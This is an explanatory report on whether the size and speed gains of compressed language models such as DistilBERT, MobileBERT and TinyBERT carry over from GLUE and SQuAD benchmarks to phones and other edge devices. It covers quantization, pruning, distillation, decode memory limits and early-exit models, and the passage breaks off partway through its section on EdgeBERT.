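# Do the size and speed gains of compressed language models carry over from benchmarks to real edge devices?

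## What compression does to a language model and how the gains are measured

Model compression is any method that makes a trained neural network smaller or able to run with fewer resources, ideally without losing much accuracy. Language models are usually compressed to run on an edge device, such as a phone, laptop or single-board computer, which does the computation itself instead of sending the text to a data centre. Running locally keeps private text on the device and works without a network connection, but the model has to stay within the device's memory and battery limits.

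Researchers first learned much of what they know about compression from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that soon became the standard starting point for software that classifies text or answers questions about it. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) lists some two dozen compressed versions of BERT, all but one of them evaluated on GLUE or SQuAD, two sets of standard language tasks. Most of the models that people now want on their phones generate text one piece at a time, so their running time is spent differently.

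### How large a model is

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has set. Their count and precision give the model's size:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

BERT-base has 110 million parameters, and Google's release stores each one in 32 bits, or 4 bytes (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *Compressing Large-Scale Transformer-Based Models*), so the model takes 440 MB. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is all the memory in each of the four phones tested in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it takes 4 GB.

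A running model uses somewhat more memory than its weights alone. Apple reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, used 17.46 GB on a laptop at 16 bits per weight and 5.61 GB at 4 bits. Cutting the bits fourfold therefore reduced memory use only 3.1-fold. The program also needs working memory, which does not necessarily shrink with the weights.

### Quantization, pruning and distillation

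A four-weight example shows what the first two methods do. Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. If the weights are 0.84, −0.31, 0.07 and −0.50, and all four inputs equal 1, the output is 0.10.

**Quantization** stores each weight in fewer bits. A simple 4-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and one shared scale, here 0.84 ÷ 7 = 0.12. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and −4. Multiplying back gives 0.84, −0.36, 0.12 and −0.48, so the output becomes 0.12 instead of 0.10. The four weights now take 16 bits instead of 128, plus a little for the scale.

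One large weight can make the shared scale too coarse for the others. If a fifth weight of 8.4 joined the group, the scale would rise to 1.2 and the four original weights would round to 1, 0, 0 and 0. Some methods therefore look for such outliers and leave them at full precision. Some phone software also quantizes activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, and they have the same problem. In an example from Cai and colleagues, 262,144 activations share one scale. With the software they tested, quantizing activations to 16 bits more than doubled speed on a phone's AI chip. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by 4.7% on one small Llama model and 20.7% on a smaller one.

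Developers can quantize a model after training or during it. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) defines post-training quantization as converting a finished model with little or no further training, and quantization-aware training as simulating low-precision arithmetic while the model trains, so that the weights adapt to the rounding. Quantization-aware training takes a lot of compute for large models, so post-training quantization is more common. Some post-training methods use a small text sample to set their rounding. Papers call this sample "calibration data", but "quantization samples" is clearer because the sample has nothing to do with whether a model's confidence is reliable.

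**Pruning** deletes weights. In the example, removing the two weights nearest zero leaves 0.84, 0, 0 and −0.50. The sparsity, or share of weights removed, is 50%, and the output changes from 0.10 to 0.34. Correcting an error this large usually requires further training, which adjusts the remaining weights.

Unstructured pruning, which sets scattered weights to zero, also brings limited speed gains. An ordinary chip still multiplies by the zeros, so the method mostly saves storage unless special hardware or software can skip them. In one case that Ganesh and colleagues cite, only 3% of the weights in BERT's main layers survived, yet the model kept 23.8% of its size because the method did not prune the large table of word representations. Structured pruning removes whole layers or whole attention heads (the parallel units with which a layer relates words to one another), so the remaining model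 has less to compute. Ganesh and colleagues timed one such model, 39% of BERT's size, at 2.76 times BERT's speed on an ordinary processor. Its scores fell by 1.86 points on average.

**Distillation** trains a new, smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, illustrate what the student can gain with a sentence that lacks its last word: "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ...". BERT gives high probability to "day" and "life", and a little to many other reasonable words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher's probabilities are 0.70 for "day", 0.25 for "life" and 0.05 for "spoon", and compare two students:

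| | day | life | spoon | Ordinary loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Student B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.07 |

When the missing word in a text is "day", ordinary training uses only the probability each student gives to "day", so both students get the same loss, −ln 0.70. The distillation loss is −Σ t ln s, summed over all the words, where t is the teacher's probability for a word and s is the student's. It penalises student B for preferring "spoon" to "life", so the teacher's second choices give the student information that the correct word alone does not. The student is also an ordinary dense network with fewer or narrower layers, so it runs faster without special hardware.

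### What GLUE and SQuAD test

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks from existing datasets. Each input is a sentence or a pair of short texts, and the answer is a label or, in one task, a similarity rating. The inputs are short. *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports median lengths for the evaluation sets of seven tasks, and none exceeds 54 tokens, the words and word pieces into which a model splits text.

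| Task | Input | What the model decides | Score | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | one sentence | acceptable English or not | Matthews correlation | – |
| SST-2 | a film-review sentence | positive or negative | accuracy | 25 |
| QQP | two questions from Quora | same meaning or not | accuracy, F1 | 28 |
| STS-B | two sentences | how similar, from 1 to 5 | correlation with human ratings | 29 |
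| MNLI | two sentences | first implies second, contradicts it, or neither | accuracy | 37–39 |
| QNLI | a question and a Wikipedia sentence | whether the sentence holds the answer | accuracy | 49 |
| MRPC | two news sentences | same meaning or not | accuracy, F1 | 54 |
| RTE | two short texts | first implies second or not | accuracy | 54 |
| WNLI | two sentences | whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | accuracy | – |

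The overall GLUE score is the plain average of the task scores. For comparison, non-experts given brief instructions and 20 examples per task averaged 87.1 (Nangia and Bowman, 2019, *Human vs. Muppet*). Compression studies often leave out tasks, most often WNLI, which has only 634 training examples, so GLUE averages from two papers may not cover the same tasks.

SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading with more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of the paragraph itself. For example, one passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the correct answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity". Studies report exact match, which is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Human F1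 was 86.8%. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds questions that cannot be answered from the passage.

SQuAD passages are longer than GLUE inputs but still fairly short. *TR-BERT* (2021) reports an average of 152 tokens for SQuAD 2.0 passages, against 656 for a set of questions about news articles and 3,117 for TriviaQA. Longer inputs require more computation. For one BERT-sized model, Kim and colleagues counted 4.45 billion arithmetic operations per SST-2 sentence and 32.12 billion per SQuAD 2.0 question. They also note that some earlier speed comparisons padded every SST-2 sentence with filler to 64 tokens, although the average sentence had 26, so removing the filler alone looks like a 2.5× speedup.

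### One pass, or one pass per word

BERT processes the whole input at once, in a single pass through its layers. For a GLUE task, a small classifier turns the output at a special marker into a label. For SQuAD, the model picks the start and end of the answer in the passage, so a ten-word answer takes no longer than a one-word answer. The latency of a model of this type, meaning the time one request takes on a stated device, is therefore the time of one pass. Ganesh and colleagues timed a pass over a 256-token input at 57.1 milliseconds on a graphics card and 750.9 milliseconds on a workstation processor.

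A generative model works in two phases. In prefill it processes the prompt, all tokens in parallel, and stores intermediate results in a cache for later use. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and every new token requires another pass through the network. Hence:

total time = prefill time + output tokens × time per token

The two phases can favour different hardware. Cai and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model quantized to 4 bits, on a OnePlus 15 phone that they had cooled beforehand. On the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built for AI arithmetic, the fastest software processed 1,463.7 prompt tokens per second but wrote only 23.0. On the phone's ordinary processor (CPU), another program processed 299.9 prompt tokens per second and wrote 55.7. Applying the formula to a 256-token prompt gives these times:

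| | Prefill | 10 output tokens: total | 256 output tokens: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | 0.17 s | 0.61 s | 11.3 s |
| CPU | 0.85 s | 1.03 s | 5.5 s |

The NPU is faster for answers shorter than about 27 output tokens, roughly a sentence, but takes twice as long for a long one. Each speed in the example is correct, but a user's waiting time depends on both phases. The number of output tokens also depends on the model, and compression can change it. Lian and colleagues found that some quantized reasoning models write longer answers.

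### Why decode waits for memory

A generative model of the usual dense design must use all its weights to write each token. The weights take up gigabytes, far more than the fast memory on the chip can hold, so they sit in main memory. In Cai and colleagues' tests, for example, one cluster of CPU cores had a 12 MB cache. The processor therefore has to read the entire model from main memory for each token. According to the phone study *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), the speed of that transfer dictates performance.

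Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, express the point in two formulas. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so for a model with n parameters:

arithmetic time per token = 2n ÷ peak operations per second

memory time per token = n × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read per second. The slower of the two steps, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic, limits the model's speed. On a Xiaomi 15 phone, Cai and colleagues measured a bandwidth of 57 to 60 GB per second for the CPU and graphics processor, and a peak of 4.23 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the graphics processor. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion operations per token, which take about 4 milliseconds. At 4 bits its weights fill 4 GB, and reading them at 60 GB per second takes 67 milliseconds,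 which limits the phone to about 15 tokens per second. At 16 bits, reading would take 267 milliseconds and limit the phone to fewer than 4 tokens per second, if the model fitted in memory. These limits are rough, but measured speeds come close to them. A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has a limit of about 17 tokens per second on that phone, and its CPU reached 13.2.

Prefill avoids the memory limit because the processor reads the weights once for the whole prompt. For a 256-token prompt, that reading still takes 67 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about a second. Data centres can also share one reading across many users' requests during decode, as *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes. A phone normally handles one request at a time, and *MNN-AECS* (2025) concludes that memory still limits decoding there. Apple's comparison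 of two MacBook Pro laptops shows the same difference between prefill and decode. The newer M5 chip has new circuits for matrix arithmetic and 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4. It produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast, and later tokens only 1.19 to 1.27 times as fast.

Bandwidth also explains why quantization speeds up the two kinds of model so differently. Ganesh and colleagues list a quantized BERT at 15% of its original size with no speedup, because standard hardware of the time ran no faster at the lower precision. BERT's single pass resembles prefill, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. In decode, halving the bits halves the bytes to read for every token, so quantization saves time directly. Consistent with this, Bi and colleagues found on real machines that going from 16 to 4 bits helped most with short prompts and long outputs, and much less with long prompts and short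 outputs.

### Parameters, operations, latency and energy

Reports of compression gains use at least four quantities, and a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in another.

A model's parameters determine its storage but not how much arithmetic it does, because it can use the same weights more than once. ALBERT, a BERT variant that shares one set of weights across all its layers, is 10.7% of BERT's size but still computes every layer, and Ganesh and colleagues measured a speedup of only 1.2× over BERT.

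The number of arithmetic operations in one pass, usually called FLOPs, is the same on every machine, so it is convenient for comparing papers but an unreliable guide to running time. *The Framework Tax* (2023) warns that such counts often fail to predict real efficiency, partly because some operations run in parallel more easily than others. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) points out that speed also depends on the hardware, the software framework and even the programmer's skill. In an extreme case from the phone tests, two programs ran the same model on the same OnePlus 15 NPU. One processed the prompt at 1,463.7 tokens per second, while the other, which left the chip's matrix unit idle, reached 115.1. FLOPs can still give a fair estimate of speed when the software is good. Kim and colleagues cut FLOPs by up to 2.1× with their own method and measured up to 2.0× the throughput on real processors.

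Users notice latency, but a latency figure means little unless it is reported with the device, the software and the lengths of input and output. Energy use drains the battery, and it does not simply follow latency. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, lowering the CPU's clock speed cut energy use by about half but speed by only about 13%. In the OnePlus example above, the NPU used 0.32 joules per output token and the CPU used 0.097, so a 256-token answer would use about 82 joules on the NPU and 25 on the CPU.

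Percentage claims about speed can mislead. Sanh and colleagues describe DistilBERT, their distilled BERT, as "60% faster" than the original. On the same set of sentence pairs, BERT took 668 seconds and DistilBERT took 410. That is a speedup of 1.63×, so DistilBERT does about 60% more work per second but takes 39% less time. A reader who took the phrase to mean 60% less time would expect 267 seconds, a speedup of 2.5×. *TR-BERT* lists DistilBERT at 2.00×, but that figure is a ratio of FLOPs, which are halved because DistilBERT has half as many layers. Reporting speedup as old time divided by new time avoids the confusion, provided both times come from the same device and the same task.

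### Two questions about carrying over

Speed is one of two separate questions about whether benchmark gains carry over to real edge devices, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The speed question is whether a gain measured on short inputs, in a single pass and often on a server, remains when a phone has to write hundreds of tokens or has been running long enough to get hot.

Compression can also change a model's behaviour without changing its average score on GLUE, so that it makes different mistakes on text unlike the benchmark's. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when the input is noisy, deliberately misleading or different in kind from the data used to train or tune it. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence, about ninety are correct.

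## DistilBERT and MobileBERT: what the benchmark speedups measured

The best-known speed figures for compressed language models come from three papers published in 2019 and 2020. Hugging Face reported that DistilBERT was 60% faster than BERT-base on a server processor. Researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University reported that MobileBERT was 5.5 times as fast as BERT-base on a phone, and a Huawei-led group reported that TinyBERT was 9.4 times as fast on a data-centre graphics card. The tests used different hardware, so the figures cannot rank the models against one another.

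### DistilBERT: half the layers

DistilBERT has nearly the same design as BERT-base, but with six layers instead of twelve. Sanh and colleagues initialized the student with every second layer of its teacher, BERT-base, then trained it for about 90 hours on eight graphics cards. A student that started from random weights scored 3.69 points lower on GLUE, a bigger drop than removing any single part of the training objective caused. That objective combined the distillation loss, the ordinary loss on hidden words, and a term that aligns the student's internal vectors with the teacher's. Removing the ordinary loss lowered the score by only 0.31 points.

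DistilBERT has 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. Dropping six of BERT's twelve layers removes about 7 million parameters per layer, but the large table of word representations stays. In a model with a bigger vocabulary, that table can make the percentage saving much smaller. Kolesnikova, Kuratov and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation of Russian Language Models with Reduction of Vocabulary*, extended the DistilBERT recipe to a Russian BERT with a vocabulary of about 120,000 word pieces. Going from twelve layers to six cut the parameters from 177.9 million to 135.5 million, a 24% reduction.

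On GLUE, DistilBERT averaged 77.0 against BERT's 79.5, which is the source of the much-quoted claim that it keeps 97% of BERT's performance. The loss was much larger on RTE, the task of deciding whether one short text implies another, where the score fell 9.4 points, from 69.3 to 59.9. Guessing would score about 50, so DistilBERT lost roughly half of BERT's margin over chance. The RTE score also fell on GLUE's hidden test set, where *TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) lists 67.0 for BERT and 58.4 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT happened to beat BERT by 2.8 points on WNLI, a tiny pronoun task that most studies leave out. Without WNLI, the average gap grows from 2.5 points to a little over 3.

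The losses were smaller on other tests. On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.46% to 92.82%. On SQuAD, F1 fell from 88.5 to 85.8, or to 86.9 after a second round of distillation on the task itself. These tests all use text of the same kind as the training data, so they don't measure performance on unfamiliar text.

Sanh and colleagues measured DistilBERT's "60% faster" figure, a speedup of 1.63×, by running the full STS-B development set on an Intel Xeon server processor, one sentence pair at a time. They do not give the input length or the number of processor threads.

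DistilBERT's developers also built a question-answering app and ran it on an iPhone 7 Plus, where the model was 71% faster than their earlier BERT-base app. If "71% faster" means the same as it does in the server results, DistilBERT ran at 1.71 times the speed, or took about 42% less time. The test excluded tokenization, the step that splits the typed text into word pieces, and the paper gives neither the times in milliseconds nor the length of the passages. The result shows that DistilBERT was also faster on a phone, but it isn't enough to predict a user's waiting time.

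### MobileBERT: one operation count, four latencies

In *MobileBERT*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach and made the model deep and thin. It has 24 layers, as many as BERT-large. Vectors of 512 numbers pass between the layers, but each layer shrinks them to 128 for most of its computation, then expands them again. The model has 25.3 million parameters, 4.3 times fewer than BERT-base. Networks this deep and narrow are hard to train, so the researchers first built a 293-million-parameter teacher whose layers pass vectors of the same size, then trained the student to copy it one layer at a time. Unlike TinyBERT, the finished model needs no further distillation for each new task.

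MobileBERT is also the clearest case of a gap between FLOPs and latency. One pass over 128 tokens takes 22.5 billion operations in BERT-base and 5.7 billion in MobileBERT, 3.9 times fewer. Yet the first version, timed on a Pixel 4 phone with four threads, took 192 milliseconds against BERT's 342, a speedup of only 1.8×. When the researchers looked at where the time went, two minor operations accounted for a considerable share of it:

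- Layer normalization rescales each vector using its own mean and spread. They replaced it with a fixed multiplication and addition, which they call NoNorm.
- Gelu is a smooth curve that the model applies to individual numbers. They replaced it with relu, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.

| Model on the Pixel 4 | Operations | Latency | Speedup | GLUE | SQuAD 1.1 F1 |
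|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 22.5 billion | 342 ms | 1× | 78.3 | 88.5 |
| MobileBERT, layer normalization and gelu | 5.7 billion | 192 ms | 1.8× | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| MobileBERT, layer normalization and relu | 5.7 billion | 167 ms | 2.0× | – | – |
| MobileBERT, NoNorm and gelu | 5.7 billion | 92 ms | 3.7× | – | – |
| MobileBERT, NoNorm and relu | 5.7 billion | 62 ms | 5.5× | 77.7 | 90.0 |

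(These GLUE averages are not comparable with those in the DistilBERT paper. Sun and colleagues used the hidden test set and skipped WNLI, while Sanh and colleagues used the development sets and included it.)

The two replacements removed 130 of the 192 milliseconds, about two thirds of the running time, without changing the operation count. BERT-base took about 15 milliseconds per billion operations, the first MobileBERT 34 and the final one 11. Using any one of these rates to predict the running times of the other two models would give large errors.

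Part of the reason is the shape of the network. For every token, BERT-base applies gelu to 36,864 numbers (12 layers of 3,072). MobileBERT has 24 layers, each with four feed-forward blocks of 512 numbers, which makes 49,152. That is a third more than in BERT-base, although MobileBERT does a quarter of the arithmetic. Software matters too. Sanh and colleagues described layer normalization as highly optimized in modern software, but they were writing about the standard frameworks of 2019. In TensorFlow Lite, the phone software that Sun and colleagues used, removing layer normalization saved 100 milliseconds.

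The faster operations lowered the GLUE score by 0.8 points and the RTE score from 70.4 to 66.2, which is still about level with BERT-base. F1 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, fell from 80.2 to 79.2. The paper therefore describes two usable models, one that slightly beats BERT on GLUE and runs 1.8 times as fast, and one that falls slightly short and runs 5.5 times as fast.

The MobileBERT paper's introduction pairs the 62-millisecond latency with SQuAD F1 scores of 90.3 and 80.2, which belong to the 192-millisecond version. The abstract gives the correct scores, 90.0 and 79.2. The difference is at most one point of F1, but *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026), a survey, repeats the pairing of 62 milliseconds with 90.3. It also gives DistilBERT a SQuAD F1 of 79.8, which appears in the text of the DistilBERT paper, although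 that paper's results table gives 86.9. The survey's figures make the F1 gap between the two models look about three times as large as it was.

### TinyBERT's 9.4× came from a server card

Jiao and colleagues open their paper by saying that large models are hard to run on devices such as mobile phones, but they measured TinyBERT's speed on a single NVIDIA K80, a graphics card for data centres. They don't state the input length or batch size for the timing. The model has four layers, 14.5 million parameters and vectors of 312 numbers, compared with 768 in BERT-base. It needs almost 19 times fewer operations than BERT but ran 9.4 times faster, about half the speedup that the operation count suggests.

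The same experiment included other small models, and together they show which kind of shrinking pays off as expected:

| Model | Layers | Width | Fewer operations | Measured speedup on the K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 768 | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| DistilBERT, shorter version | 4 | 768 | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| Small BERT | 4 | 512 | 6.6× | 5.7× |
| TinyBERT | 4 | 312 | 18.8× | 9.4× |

Removing whole layers cut running time in proportion to the reduction in arithmetic, but narrowing them saved proportionally less time, and the shortfall grew as the layers got thinner. Sanh and colleagues had given this as their reason for removing layers, having found that width affected computing efficiency less than depth when the number of parameters was held fixed. MobileBERT's disappointing first version fits the same pattern, since it has twice as many layers as BERT-base and each is much thinner.

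TinyBERT's accuracy also depends on extra training, which the speedup does not measure. To reach its GLUE average of 77.0, the model has to be distilled again for every task, on training sets enlarged with up to 20 altered copies of each example. Without the altered copies, the average over the four scores the researchers checked dropped from 75.6 to 68.4. On SQuAD 1.1, Sun and colleagues list TinyBERT at an F1 of 82.1, 6.4 points below BERT-base, so the 9.4× speedup for question answering comes with that loss in accuracy.

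### What a fixed length of 128 tokens leaves out

Sun and colleagues fixed every input at 128 tokens, which is a sensible way to compare models because each processes the same amount of input. But real texts vary in length. GLUE texts typically have only 25 to 54 tokens, so most of a 128-token input would be padding, which the phone still processes. The speed ratio between two models may be similar for shorter inputs, but the measured times overstate the wait for a short message if the app can run without padding.

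For question answering, the error is in the opposite direction. Yinkfu (2025), in *Improving QA Efficiency with DistilBERT*, counted an average of 120 words per passage and 10 per question in SQuAD's training set, with the longest passage at 653 words. Words often split into several tokens, so the average input would not fit into 128 tokens. Yinkfu trained with the usual SQuAD limit of 384 tokens, as did the consortium of phone and chip makers behind MLPerf Mobile, an industry speed test that uses MobileBERT on SQuAD as its language task (Reddi, Kanter and colleagues, 2020, *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark*). Yinkfu's code drops any text beyond the limit, so an answer there is lost.

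The MobileBERT paper gives no latency for a 384-token input. As a rough estimate, if time grew in proportion to length, MobileBERT would take about 190 milliseconds and BERT-base just over a second on the same phone. The real figures would probably be somewhat higher, because each layer compares every token with every other, and that part of the work grows with the square of the length. The speedup might well stay near 5.5×. MobileBERT's estimated time is still quick, but it is three times the latency that people quote next to the SQuAD score.

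Small boards can also limit input length. In *On the Sustainability of AI Inferences in the Edge* (2025), the tested models' accuracy stayed consistent across devices, but their speed, power use and memory use varied. A Jetson Nano, which has its own graphics processor, could run TinyBERT and a larger model on longer inputs than a Raspberry Pi could.

The timed pass does not include all of the time a user waits. The iPhone test left out tokenization, and MLPerf Mobile does not measure the time spent preparing inputs or processing outputs. These steps take the same time whichever model runs, so they reduce the overall speedup, and they matter more when the model is faster. If they took a hypothetical 10 milliseconds, MobileBERT's total would be 72 milliseconds against BERT's 352, and the speedup would fall from 5.5× to 4.9×.

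Neither paper timed start-up, where compression probably helps more than the papers claim. An app has to load the weights before its first answer, and MobileBERT's take up about 100 MB against BERT-base's 440 MB. The papers also omit the spread between runs, whereas MLPerf Mobile reports the latency that 90% of at least 1,024 requests stay under, which is closer to what a user notices. Neither paper covers long use, when phones slow down as they heat up.

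Latency also depends on software. Reddi and colleagues warn that a general-purpose Android interface can run a model 10% slower than the chip maker's own software, or as much as seven times slower where support is buggy. Between their first two rounds of tests, six months apart, latency roughly halved across the tasks as phones moved to a new generation of chips. The 62 milliseconds therefore applies to a Pixel 4 running the 2020 version of TensorFlow Lite, and a newer phone would probably give a different figure.

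Sun and colleagues quantized MobileBERT to 8 bits, which made it another four times smaller and left its SQuAD F1 at 90.0, but they gave no latency for the quantized version. In the first MLPerf Mobile round, all three phone chip makers ran the image tasks in 8 bits, mostly on dedicated AI circuits, but ran MobileBERT in 16 bits on the graphics processor. Reddi and colleagues explain that most AI circuits of the time lacked efficient support for anything other than vision. Quantization therefore made the model smaller, but phones could not yet provide the speedup that 8 bits might have brought.

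### What later measurements found

Several groups, using quite different machines, have since timed distilled models against their teachers, which have twice as many layers. Each speedup in this table is the teacher's reported time divided by the distilled model's.

| Device | Input | Full model | Half the layers | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon server processor (2019) | STS-B pairs, length not stated | 668 s | 410 s | 1.6× |
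| Galaxy S20 phone, processor (2021) | 128 tokens | 352 ms | 188 ms | 1.9× |
| Galaxy S20 phone, graphics processor (2021) | 128 tokens | 147 ms | 86 ms | 1.7× |
| Desktop processor, Russian BERT (2022) | 16 texts of 512 tokens | 5,283 ms | 2,335 ms | 2.3× |
| Desktop graphics card, Russian BERT (2022) | 16 texts of 512 tokens | 186.6 ms | 55.3 ms | 3.4× |
| Laptop processor (2025) | SQuAD question, padded to 512 tokens | 0.30 s | 0.12 s | 2.5× |
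| Raspberry Pi 5, GPT-2 (2025) | 50 tokens | 0.50 s | 0.19 s | 2.6× |

The phone rows are the most trustworthy. In *A Compression-Compilation Framework for On-mobile Real-time BERT Applications*, Niu, Kong and colleagues (2021) ran each model 100 times under five combinations of software and processor, and DistilBERT was 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast as BERT in all of them. They also timed BERT-base in TensorFlow Lite at 352 milliseconds, close to the 342 milliseconds that Sun and colleagues measured on a different phone.

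The larger speedups need more caution. Yinkfu averaged DistilBERT's time over only five questions and does not state how many were used for BERT's 0.30 seconds. Xu, Xu and Mandic (2025) obtained the Raspberry Pi figure in *TensorSLM* by timing GPT-2, an early text-generating model, against its distilled version. GPT-2's time varied by 0.19 seconds either way, so the true ratio could be between about 1.6× and 3.6×. Kolesnikova and colleagues averaged over 100 runs, so noise is unlikely to explain their 2.3× and 3.4× speedups. However, removing half the layers should not give more than a 2× speedup, and they note that the teacher and student used different implementations. The student was faster and had a smaller file, but it needed more working memory on the processor than its teacher (2,177 MB against 1,550 MB), which could prevent it from running on a device with little memory.

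Even with those doubts, DistilBERT's speedup has carried over well. None of the later tests found a smaller speedup than the 1.63× that Sanh and colleagues reported, and most found a larger one. The claim was modest, the paper named the test device, and removing whole layers leaves a network that standard software can already run.

MobileBERT's 5.5× speedup has less independent support. Niu and colleagues compared it with BERT-base after optimizing both models with their own compiler, which merges neighbouring operations so that the phone stores fewer intermediate results. They do not list MobileBERT's times, but the speedups they report for their own model imply that MobileBERT was about 3.5 times as fast as BERT on the phone's processor and 2.7 times as fast on its graphics processor. These numbers are shaky because the same passage gives a 5.2× advantage over BERT where the latency table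 gives 4.0×. A smaller speedup is still plausible, since MobileBERT gained much of its lead by dropping operations that TensorFlow Lite ran slowly, and better software can speed up some of those operations for BERT as well.

The same study shows how much of a headline speedup can come from changes other than compression. With the new compiler and the graphics processor, the uncompressed BERT-base took 147 milliseconds, less than DistilBERT's 188 in TensorFlow Lite. Niu and colleagues report a speedup of up to 7.8× for their own compressed model, which took 45 milliseconds against BERT's 352. Running that model in the same software as BERT took 98 milliseconds, a 3.6× speedup, and the compiler and graphics processor supplied the other 2.2×. The combined figure fairly describes what a user would gain by switching the model, compiler and processor together, but it overstates the gain from compression.

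Removing parameters from other parts of a model has been a less reliable way to speed it up than removing layers. Xu and colleagues compressed GPT-2's table of word representations as far as they could, which cut the model from 124 million parameters to 86 million but barely changed the operation count. On the Raspberry Pi 5, the average time per text rose from 0.50 to 0.71 seconds because the program had to rebuild each word's representation before using it. The runs varied a lot, but two larger versions of GPT-2 also became slower, by 26% and 17%. The researchers conclude that operation counts do not fully predict latency on the device, and they recommend the method for saving memory and energy.

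Pruning can fail in the same way on current models. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) covers tests of generative models on a graphics card, ordinary processors and a Raspberry Pi 4B. The researchers removed whole units from the feed-forward layers and ran the pruned models in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. The pruned files were smaller, but the pruned models ran more slowly than the originals in every controlled comparison on a processor. Further training did not return their quality to its original level.

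## Early-exit models: speedups that depend on the input

Removing whole layers has been a dependable way to speed up BERT, partly because the speedup is the same for every text of a given length. Early exit also skips layers, but the number depends on the input, with easy texts leaving the model early and hard ones going through every layer. It makes the model faster but slightly larger, because all the original weights have to stay on the device and early exit adds a few more. Developers often combine it with compression and evaluate it on the same GLUE tasks.

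### How a model stops early

In an early-exit BERT, a small classifier sits after each of the twelve layers. The program then works through these steps:

1. One layer processes the input.
2. That layer's classifier gives a probability to each possible label.
3. If the probabilities pass a confidence test, the program returns the answer and skips the remaining layers.
4. If they fail, the next layer runs and the steps repeat. The last layer always gives an answer.

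The simplest test for stopping early checks whether the highest probability exceeds a threshold. DeeBERT, an early-exit BERT from 2020, uses entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability. With two labels, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.20, while 0.70 and 0.30 give 0.61. *EdgeBERT* (Tambe, Hooper and colleagues, 2020) used 0.23 as one of its entropy thresholds for film reviews, and at that threshold only the 0.95 prediction would stop the model. PABEE, also from 2020, uses "patience" and stops once several classifiers in a row agree.

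The classifiers work only if the model has been trained for them. In an experiment in *LEAP* (2026), a model trained without an exit objective never exited early. With that objective, 91.9% of inputs exited at layer 7, and the number of layers computed on STS-B fell by a factor of 1.80.

The average cost depends on where the inputs leave:

expected cost = Σ (share of inputs leaving at layer i × cost of layers 1 to i)

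If all layers cost the same, the speedup is the total number of layers divided by the average exit layer. Bajpai and Hanawal (2024), in *CEEBERT*, report speedups this way, as do many other early-exit papers. Here is an illustration with invented shares for a 12-layer model:

| | Leave at layer 4 | Leave at layer 6 | Run all 12 | Average exit layer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy texts | 60% | 20% | 20% | 6 | 2.0× |
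| Hard texts | 10% | 20% | 70% | 10 | 1.2× |

Even among the easy texts, one in five takes the full model's time, so a user would notice uneven waits.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to run the classifiers. In *Apparate*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that inputs that did not exit DeeBERT early ran 19.5% slower on server hardware. If that overhead is spread evenly over the layers, the 2.0× speedup in the table falls to about 1.7×, and the 1.2× speedup falls to about 1.0×.

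### EdgeBERT: finishing on time with less energy

Tambe and colleagues designed a chip and a compressed model together, and they used early exit mainly to save energy. They started from ALBERT, whose layers share weights, and pruned 60% of its word table and 50% to 80% of its other weights, using distillation from the unpruned model to protect accuracy. They also quantized weights and activations to 8 bits and switched off seven or eight of the twelve attention heads. The chip stores the word table in on-chip memory that keeps its contents without power.

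After the first layer, the chip looks up the entropy in a small table that predicts the layer where the sentence will exit. It then lowers its clock speed and voltage so that the sentence finishes just within a time limit of 50 to 100 milliseconds. This saves energy because energy use grows with the square of the voltage. The model stops at the predicted layer even if the entropy is still high, so a hard sentence cannot exceed the limit.

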